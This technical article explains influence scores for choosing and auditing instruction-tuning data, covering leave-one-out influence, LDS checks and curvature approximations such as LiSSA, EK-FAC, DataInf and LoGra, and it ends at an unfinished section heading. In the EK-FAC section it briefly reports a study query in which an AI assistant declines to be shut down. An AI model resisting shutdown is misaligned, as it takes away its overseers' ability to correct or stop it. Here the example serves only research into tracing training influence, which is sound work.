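# Influence scores for choosing instruction-tuning data, and how well they separate helpful from misleading examples

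## Instruction tuning and what it means for an example to help or mislead

An influence score estimates how much one training example changes a trained model's behaviour on a chosen target. In instruction tuning, language model developers use these scores to pick a small training set from a large collection of examples and to find examples that make the model's behaviour worse. Both uses need a careful definition of "helping", because the same example can help with one target and hurt another.

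A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After pretraining, it continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and desired responses, such as a request to summarise an attached email and a good summary of it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls this step "supervised fine-tuning" and describes it as standard practice in many language-model pipelines.

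The arithmetic differs from pretraining mainly in which tokens count. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the loss (the model's prediction error, which training tries to lower) covers only the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log P_\theta(r_{ij} \mid p_i, r_{i1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1})}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th instruction with any attached input, $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of its response, $|r_i|$ is the response's length in tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the desired response.

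This is a convention, and maybe not the best one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on instruction and response tokens, and the conventional weighting never had the best average over five benchmarks. The best weighting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, but this overstates the advantage because the best of 35 settings was picked after the scores were known. The formula also weights every token equally, so long responses affect training more than short ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of openly released instruction-tuned models, describes how common training software could switch to weighting each example equally without the developer noticing. An example's influence depends on details like these as well as on its text.

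### The pool, the query set and the budget

The candidate pool is the collection of instruction examples from which a developer chooses, and the budget is the number of examples the developer may select. Research on selection has mostly used pools of 100,000 to 200,000 examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used pools of up to 5.8 million. The target is the behaviour the developer wants to change, and a small set of examples called the query set represents it. Query sets in that paper contain tens to hundreds of examples.

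With these pieces Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the goal as

$$\hat S = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

where $D$ is the pool, $B$ the budget, $q_1, \dots, q_M$ the query set, and $\theta_S$ the parameters after training on the subset $S$. The average on the right is the query loss. Nobody can solve this exactly, since it would mean training on every possible subset.

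Query loss is a stand-in for what the developer cares about, usually a task score. In one experiment, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on sets of 500 examples. Training on the examples that a sentence encoder placed closest to the query set gave better scores on four of five tasks than training on the examples closest by gradient, even though it left the query loss much higher. So an example can be helpful in the strict sense used here, lowering query loss, without improving the task score.

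### One training step

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to $\theta$. The gradient of the loss on an example $x$, written $\nabla \ell(x;\theta)$, is the vector of rates at which that loss changes as each parameter changes. Plain gradient descent steps against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)$$

with $\eta_t$, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. (Real training averages or sums gradients over a small batch.) Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a blog post about a selection method, approximates what such a step does to the loss on a query $z$. With the sign written out, the change is about $-\eta_t \langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t), \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)\rangle$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on $x$ also lowers the loss on $z$, and if they point in opposite directions it raises it.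 That covers one small step. A full run takes thousands, and later steps can undo earlier ones.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second to compute each update, so the update after an example depends partly on earlier examples. Many developers also save memory with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. According to Princeton University's figures, LoRA trains about 100 million parameters for a model of 7 billion, so each gradient has roughly one-seventieth as many entries.

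### Leave-one-out influence and its sign

The most direct way to find an example's influence is to train twice, once with it and once without, and compare. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out influence of a training example $z_i$ on a query $q$ as

$$I(z_i, q) = \ell(\theta_{D \setminus z_i}; q) - \ell(\theta_D; q)$$

that is, the query's loss without the example minus its loss with it. For a whole query set, one averages over the queries. A positive value means that including the example lowers query loss, and such an example is helpful. A negative value means that including it raises query loss, and the example is misleading. The name invites confusion with leave-one-out cross-validation, which also drops single examples but, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, does so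 to estimate how well a model generalises.

The sign of an influence score varies between papers, so readers have to check it each time. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) gives positive scores to examples that reduce loss, which it calls proponents, and negative scores to those that increase it, which it calls opponents. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure how the query's loss changes when a training example gets extra weight. Extra weight on a helpful example lowers the loss, so helpful examples have negative scores. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, keep that convention and read positive scores as harmful. From here on, a positive score always means a helpful example, whatever sign the original paper used.

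### Three training examples

A model small enough to retrain by hand illustrates most of the difficulties with the definition. Suppose the model predicts a single constant $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ on an example $y$, and the training set is 1, 2 and 9. The mean minimizes the total loss, so $\theta = 4$. Dropping each example in turn and retraining gives exact leave-one-out influences for two queries, one at 2 and one at 9.

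| Example removed | New $\theta$ | Loss, query at 2 | Influence | Loss, query at 9 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | | 12.5 | |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.125 | +4.125 | 6.125 | −6.375 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 8 | −4.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −1.875 | 28.125 | +15.625 |

The 9 is misleading for the query at 2, because removing it lowers the loss from 2 to 0.125. The same example is by far the most helpful one for the query at 9, where removing it more than doubles the loss. "Misleading" describes an example's relation to a query set, not a flaw in the example itself, so a developer who changes the query set has to score the pool again.

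Influence also differs from resemblance. The training example at 2 is identical to the first query, yet the example at 1 has more influence on it because it counteracts the 9 more strongly. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) uses a related case to argue that leave-one-out is not a gold standard. Removing an exact copy of the query from the training data may barely change the loss, although one would expect the copy to rank first. This is a practical problem for instruction pools with many near-duplicates. If ten examples teach the same thing, each looks worthless alone because the other nine still teach it when that one is removed.

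Influence also depends on the rest of the training set. With the 9 gone, $\theta$ is 1.5. Removing the 1 as well raises $\theta$ to 2 and reduces the loss on the first query to zero. The 1 was helpful only because it offset the 9, so it misleads once the 9 is removed. The influence of a group can also differ from the sum of its members' influences. Removing the 1 and the 2 together leaves $\theta = 9$ and raises the loss on the first query by 22.5, more than three times the sum of their separate influences (6.625). Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples tend to have a joint effect larger than the sum of their single effects.

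Leaving out whole datasets has a similar effect at full scale. *Tulu 3* includes an experiment that drops synthetic examples aimed at mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, rose from 46.8 to 48.9. The drop on IFEval is too large to be chance, but the rise on TruthfulQA might be.

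### Why nobody retrains once per example

Leave-one-out influence for a training set of $n$ examples takes $n + 1$ training runs. Koh and Liang called this "prohibitively slow" in 2017, when models were much smaller than they are now. Instruction tuning for the final 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* took 32 GPUs six hours, or 192 GPU-hours, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 64 GPUs fifty hours. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a training mix of 939,104 prompts derived from the Tulu 3 data. At 192 GPU-hours per run, one run per prompt would take about 180 million GPU-hours, or 20,600 years on a single GPU. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports an eightfold speed-up over an earlier codebase, which would reduce the total to about 2,600 GPU-years for one model and one training set.

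Even if one could retrain the model without each example, the measured effect would be mostly noise. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data produces a somewhat different model each time. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that differed only in their random seed had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, and three runs of the larger model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The effect of one example in 939,104 will almost always be far smaller than these differences. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs needed grows with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the tolerable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. All practical influence scores are therefore estimates that avoid retraining for each example.

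### Two uses for a score, and two ways to check it

A developer who has a score for every example can keep the highest-scoring ones up to the budget, or remove the lowest-scoring ones and train on the rest. Removal is closer to what leave-one-out measures, which is the effect of a small change to an otherwise complete training set. In the three-point example, removing the lowest-scoring example for the query at 2 takes out the 9, which is the right choice. Keeping only the highest-scoring example leaves just the 1, with a loss of 0.5, while training on the 2 alone would have given zero loss. The scores were exact, but they measured the effect of removing one example from three, and the developer needed to know the effect of training on one alone.

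Researchers check influence scores in two ways. The more common one in work on influence estimation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), from *TRAK* (2023).

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of one size, for example half of the full set.
2. Train a model on each subset, ideally several times with different seeds, and record the average loss on a query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. A higher total predicts a lower loss.
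4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results across the subsets. This compares only the two rankings: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the reverse order. Then average over queries.

The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) use 100 subsets with several seeds each. Even 50 subsets with five seeds each require 250 training runs, so most LDS results come from small models.

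An LDS also depends on how much data the subsets leave out. For the query at 2, the exact leave-one-out scores rank the losses perfectly over the three two-example subsets, so the LDS is 1. Over the three single-example subsets, they wrongly put the 1 ahead of the 2, and the LDS is 0.5. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the same tendency in neural networks, where a method with near-perfect LDS when 1% of the data was removed at random had a lower LDS when 20% was removed.

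Seed noise lowers the measured correlation further, for good and bad methods alike. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that with $R$ seeds per subset the correlation shrinks by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed noise to the real variation between subsets. (The formula is for Pearson correlation, but rank correlation behaves much the same.) They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With five seeds, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.77 on the first and 0.96 on the second, and adding subsets would not bring either score closer to 1. Using few subsets adds a separate bias. By correcting for seed noise, Vary and colleagues reproduce a standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.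 Values published before this correction are hard to compare across papers unless the task and number of seeds match.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that LDS depends only on rank, so it cannot show whether predicted changes are the right size. Scores that are all a hundred times too large get the same LDS as correct ones. This hardly matters for choosing the top-ranked examples, but it does matter for deciding whether removing an example is worth the trouble.

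The other check is to train a model on the subset that the scores select and measure its performance. Ivison and colleagues do this with 10,000 examples per method and compare the results with random subsets, averaged over three runs. This check needs only one or a few runs per method and task, and it directly measures the performance the developer cares about. But the result also depends on the rest of the procedure, including the rule that turns scores into a subset, the budget and the task metric, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the scores are poor. The two checks can easily disagree because LDS tests random subsets, often containing half the data, while the 10,000 selected examples are under 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million and as far from random as the method can make them.

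## Influence functions: estimating an example's effect from curvature

An influence function estimates leave-one-out influence from a single trained model, without retraining. It combines the gradient on the query, the gradient on the training example and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can move an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) mention a similar method from 1972 and note that the statisticians' experiments were small, such as a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their paper brought influence functions to neural networks by showing how to compute them without writing out the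 Hessian.

### Deriving the score

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$. To derive the influence function, we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and calculate how $\hat\theta$ changes.

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero: $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. With the extra weight, training minimizes $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
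3. Write $\Delta = \theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ for the shift. If it is small, both gradients change almost linearly between the two points, so
$$\varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta) + \left[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z;\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0,$$
where $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is gone because of step 1.
4. The term $\varepsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z;\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities. Dropping it and solving for the shift gives $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$.
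5. By the chain rule, the loss on a query $q$ changes by about $\nabla \ell(q;\hat\theta)^\top \Delta$.

Removing $z$ takes away its whole weight, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The estimated influence is therefore

$$I(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

As before, a positive value marks a helpful example. For a query set, the average query gradient replaces $\nabla \ell(q;\hat\theta)$.

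The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, the other examples constrain the parameters, so one example can hardly move them. A single example can move them much further in a flat direction, so the inverse Hessian gives its gradient more weight there. Koh and Liang illustrated this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 looked harmful. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful. The method's main advantage for finding misleading examples is that it can identify an example that resembles the query but raises its loss.

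### The three-point example

The constant that minimizes the loss on 1, 2 and 9 is $\hat\theta = 4$. At this minimum, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient on an example $y$ is $4 - y$, so the gradient is 2 on the query at 2 and $-5$ on the 9. Removing the 9 changes the query's loss by an estimated $\frac13 \times 2 \times (-5) = -3.33$. The same calculation gives the estimates for removing the 1 and the 2.

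| Example removed | Predicted shift in $\theta$ | Actual shift | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 | +4.125 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +1 | +1.33 | +2.5 |
| 9 | −1.67 | −2.5 | −3.33 | −1.875 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, from most helpful to most misleading, but the wrong sizes. All three predicted shifts are two-thirds of the actual ones because step 4 dropped a term. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, so $\theta$ moves further than predicted. Putting the term back gives the exact shifts. The chain rule adds another error because it treats the query loss as a straight line. Removing the 9 moves $\theta$ from 4 to 1.5, past the query, so the loss falls and then rises again, which a straight line can't capture.

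Both errors shrink as the training set grows. With 100,000 examples instead of three, the predicted shift would be only 0.001% too small. But a developer should be careful about ranking examples by the absolute size of their estimated effects, because here the estimates give the 9 the largest effect of the three, even though removing it has the smallest.

Selecting from a pool means adding examples, not removing them. Grosse and colleagues point out that the first-order estimates for adding and removing an example differ only in sign. When a second 9 is added to the three points, the estimated increase in the query's loss is 3.33 and the actual increase is 3.28, so here the estimate is much more accurate for addition than for removal.

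The estimate can be far off for large changes to the training set. The estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, so the predicted change from removing the 1 and the 2 together is +3.33, while the actual change is +22.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds the next term of the approximation, which made the estimates correlate better with the results of retraining for linear models. Keeping a small subset of a large pool is also a large change, so first-order scores aren't guaranteed to be accurate for it.

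### When the assumptions fail: damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

In addition to a small change, the derivation requires the model to be at a minimum of its training loss and the Hessian to be invertible. Language models usually meet neither of these last two conditions. As Grosse and colleagues explain, developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting, and large networks have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along the directions connecting those settings, so inverting the Hessian amounts to dividing by zero. Away from a minimum, the curvature in some directions can even be negative. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, so a helpful example may appear misleading.

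The formula also omits the learning rate, the optimizer and the order of the examples. These matter in a short instruction-tuning run, although they would not if every successful run ended at the same unique minimum.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. The inverse then multiplies a gradient's component in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.91 where the curvature is 1, and from 100 to 9.1 where it is 0.01. Damping changes the flat directions most. If $\lambda$ is far larger than nearly all of the curvature, the score is nearly just a dot product of two gradients. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature.

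Koh and Liang tested the damped formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The test was fairly easy, because each retraining run started from the trained weights and so probably ended near them, where the formula applies.

Damping alone has to be large if the Hessian has strongly negative curvature, so most recent work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. This keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters:

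$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}} J_i$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, $G$ never has negative curvature because it leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative. For language models, $G$ also equals the Fisher information matrix, so researchers can estimate it from ordinary gradients on tokens sampled from the model.

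After these two repairs, the formula no longer approximates leave-one-out retraining. Grosse and colleagues adopt an earlier reinterpretation, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained model changes when one example is given slightly more weight, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. The damped score estimates this change. Retraining from scratch without the example can give a different result, so even an accurate estimate of the PBRF can be a poor estimate of the example's influence.

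### Solving for one vector at a time

A LoRA run with 100 million trainable parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, which would take about 40 petabytes to store at four bytes each. The scores can be computed without storing the whole matrix, using the vector $s = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell(q)$, which has one entry per trainable parameter. The score of each pool example is then the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient.

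Those dot products still require a gradient for every example, and computing the gradients takes about as much compute as one training pass over the pool. That is feasible for 200,000 instruction examples, but Grosse and colleagues estimated that a full pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars per query. To reduce this, they either scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or compressed the query vectors enough to hold hundreds in memory and score them all in one pass over the data.

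Iterative solvers find $s$ with Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient and doesn't require forming the Hessian. Conjugate gradient minimizes the function $\frac12 t^\top H t - t^\top \nabla \ell(q)$, which is lowest at $t = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(q)$. Each step goes through all the training data, and the method fails if the function curves downwards in any direction. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports this failure on vision-language models, where the solver kept running into negative curvature and stopped early, which made the influence scores unstable.

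LiSSA works with small batches instead. It relies on the matrix version of the series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which holds for $a$ between 0 and 2. Starting from $r_0 = \nabla \ell(q)$, it repeats

$$r_j = \nabla \ell(q) + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from one batch and $\alpha$ is a step size small enough to keep the series from blowing up. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ settles near $s$. LiSSA stores only a few vectors and, if it runs long enough, discards nothing. Time is the problem. Koh and Liang used ten repeats of 5,000 steps for a logistic regression on 55,000 images, and every new query starts the process again.

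*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the series early, after $J$ steps, is nearly the same as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.01. If the user had set $\lambda$ to 0.001, the effective damping would be about 0.011, eleven times the chosen value.

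### EK-FAC: a compact model of the curvature

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the curvature matrix with a simpler one that is easy to invert for every query. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to vision models with 300 million parameters.

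It first ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer. A layer that turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its block still has $(MP)^2$ entries. For a single token, the gradient with respect to these weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. Plain K-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent. The block then factors into an $M \times M$ matrix $A$ for the inputs and a $P \times P$ matrix $S$ for the output gradients, and inverting the block only requires inverting these two matrices.

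Splitting the block distorts the amount of curvature in each direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, combined in pairs) and measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. K-FAC also treats the gradients of the tokens in a training sequence as independent, although they are correlated. EK-FAC partly corrects this by using the gradient of the whole sequence when it measures the curvature, but any error in the directions remains.

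Fitting takes a pass over a sample of the data, once per model. Each query then needs only matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention weights and scored only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) points out that when attention is included, using separate blocks for the query and key weights sets their interaction to zero, even though updates to the two are strongly correlated.

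On an 810-million-parameter language model and several small networks, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries. The larger models were not checked against the PBRF.

The influential sequences changed a great deal with model size. For one query, a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down, the 810-million-parameter model's top sequences only shared short strings of words with the reply. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with the crew who are about to leave it behind. But the study also found that influence fell to nearly zero when a training sequence had its key phrases in the opposite order from the query, which would be odd if the larger model had learned the underlying fact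 or theme in a general way. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study scored pretraining text, leaving the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning for later work.

### DataInf: a formula for LoRA

DataInf avoids both the iterations and the eigenvectors. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, estimate a layer's curvature as the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$ for that layer. The exact calculation would add damping to this average and invert the result. DataInf inverts the damped matrix for each example separately and averages the inverses:

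$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Each matrix on the right has a closed-form inverse, so the calculation reduces to dot products between gradients. Its time and memory grow linearly with the number of parameters in a layer, whereas the time for exact inversion grows with the cube of that number and the memory with its square.

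The two sides are not equal. In the three-point example, the squared gradients are 9, 4 and 25, so the inverse of their average is 0.079 and the average of their inverses is 0.134. With one parameter, the difference only rescales every score by the same factor, but with many parameters it can change their order. The worst-case error that Kwon and colleagues derive grows with the square of the layer's size, so they recommend the method for LoRA, where each layer has few trainable parameters.

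In the DataInf paper's tests on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, DataInf scored 4,500 examples in 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took over three hours. On one dataset, its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA. The LiSSA figure is weak evidence of how accurate that method can be, because the comparison allowed it only ten steps. Here too, "exact" refers to the damped formula with each layer treated separately, not to retraining.

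The DataInf paper also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths problem, with 90 training examples of each, and counted how many of the 90 top-scoring examples were of the same type as the query. DataInf averaged 99.9% and gradient dot products 25.8%. On sentence-editing tasks, both methods scored above 98%. This is good evidence that curvature can matter a lot in LoRA fine-tuning, though recognizing a problem's type is much easier than predicting which examples lower the loss.

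When there are few examples, the curvature estimate is weak because its damped inverse is just a constant multiplier in every direction that the examples' gradients do not span. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* examined the same kind of estimate, the empirical Fisher matrix, and found that influence rankings barely changed from one set of examples to another (a rank correlation of 0.993). This stability may mean only that the curvature had little effect on the rankings.

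### TRAK and LoGra: shorter gradients

Shortening the gradients first also makes the matrix manageable. If each gradient has $k$ numbers instead of 100 million, the curvature matrix is $k \times k$ and an ordinary computer can invert it. With $k = 4{,}096$, the gradients for a pool of 200,000 examples take up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 40 terabytes at full length. The developer can store them once and score any later query with little more than dot products.

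*TRAK*, the paper that introduced LDS, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It also treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, which makes the problem close to logistic regression with gradients as inputs. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes match closely for logistic regression. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that TRAK uses a small number of model checkpoints, each of which requires its own full set of gradients.

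For a large layer, the random matrix is itself a problem, because one that shortens 67 million numbers to 4,096 has 275 billion entries. LoGra avoids this with what *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) calls Kronecker-factored projections. A token's gradient in one layer is a product of two vectors, so LoGra can shorten each vector separately without building the full gradient. The projection can be random, or it can keep the directions in which the data vary most. *OptiSelect* (2026) credits LoGra with making influence queries feasible at GPT scale. A more recent method, LoRIF, compresses the stored gradients further by representing them as low-rank factors.

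To compare the methods, take one layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, or 67 million weights.

| Method | Numbers stored for this layer | What it discards | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact block of $G$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ | interactions with other layers | one very large multiplication |
| LiSSA | 67 million per vector | nothing, if it converges | up to thousands of Hessian-vector products |
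| EK-FAC | 352 million, once per model | interactions between layers and between its chosen directions | a few matrix multiplications |
| DataInf, with LoRA of rank 8 | 164,000 per vector | interactions between layers, plus the error from averaging inverses | two passes over the training gradients |
| LoGra, shortening both vectors to 64 | 4,096 per example, plus a matrix of 17 million | everything outside the projected directions | dot products with stored gradients |

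Except for LoGra, every row also needs the gradients of the pool examples, either from storage or from a new pass over the pool.

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

More accurate curvature doesn't necessarily produce better scores, because the formula depends on assumptions that trained networks break. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and computed scores with five versions of the curvature, from the exact Hessian down to K-FAC. To measure LDS, they retrained each type of network 5,000 times, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

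LDS was lower when the curvature was less accurate. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix had the highest scores, which were close, followed in order by Gauss–Newton with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The gaps were larger in deeper networks and smaller after long training. The next table shows how much each of the four simplifications contributed to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network. "Matrix error" measures how far each approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian.

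| Simplification | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS lost, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS lost, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian → Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| → separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| → EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| → K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Matrix error is a poor guide to which simplification lowers LDS most. After ten epochs, the switch to Gauss–Newton adds almost nothing to the matrix error but causes most of the loss in LDS. K-FAC's misjudged eigenvalues account for most of the matrix error in most settings but only 18% to 46% of the loss in LDS, although the abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of both to them.

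The ten-epoch result is a concern for instruction tuning because training normally stops well before convergence, and LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf all avoid the exact Hessian in practice. But the result may not carry over, since a pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with a fairly low loss, while these networks started from random weights. Hong and colleagues also discarded the flattest directions instead of using damping, and they tested no transformers.

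Measurements by Hong and colleagues undercut one argument for EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi derive a limit on EK-FAC's error that depends only on how well it estimates the curvature along each direction, and they conclude that for large models the error is much smaller than LiSSA's. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's directions are the true ones. Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC's directions diverge more from the true ones in deeper networks, and correcting the eigenvalues cannot fix this error.

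More computation can improve the EK-FAC solution. Wang and colleagues start from it and refine it with LiSSA-like steps, using the EK-FAC matrix to speed up progress in flat directions. Their method, ASTRA, usually converged in under 200 steps. It had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of their tests, which ranged from small regression networks to GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA's LDS was typically around 0.5 with a single trained model and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over several training runs. The largest gain was on an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.25 on that classifier, compared with 0.6 for ASTRA with averaging.

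They also found that much of the useful information is in the flat directions. LDS dropped sharply when they kept only the high-curvature directions, and it continued to rise long after the solver had converged in those directions. Heavy damping, early stopping, and projections that keep only the directions of greatest variation (an option in LoGra) may therefore lose useful information.

The most direct comparison on language models is *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence scores could find the sentences responsible. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar,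 which estimates curvature from shortened gradients, was slightly ahead on facts. Gradient similarity without any curvature was consistently the weakest, so some curvature helped here too. Unlike in the digit experiments, the eigenvalue correction brought no clear improvement. The researchers shortened the gradients before applying K-FAC and measured retrieval rather than LDS, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

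Even the better methods often gave high ranks to sentences that lacked the relevant construction or fact. For the largest model, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the relevant construction reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few". It reached only 30% for reflexive pronouns like "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France. Such sentences could still be helpful in the strict sense, since a model may learn part of a fact from them, but the experiment did not test this by retraining without them.

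## Gradient similarity over a training run: TracIn and LESS

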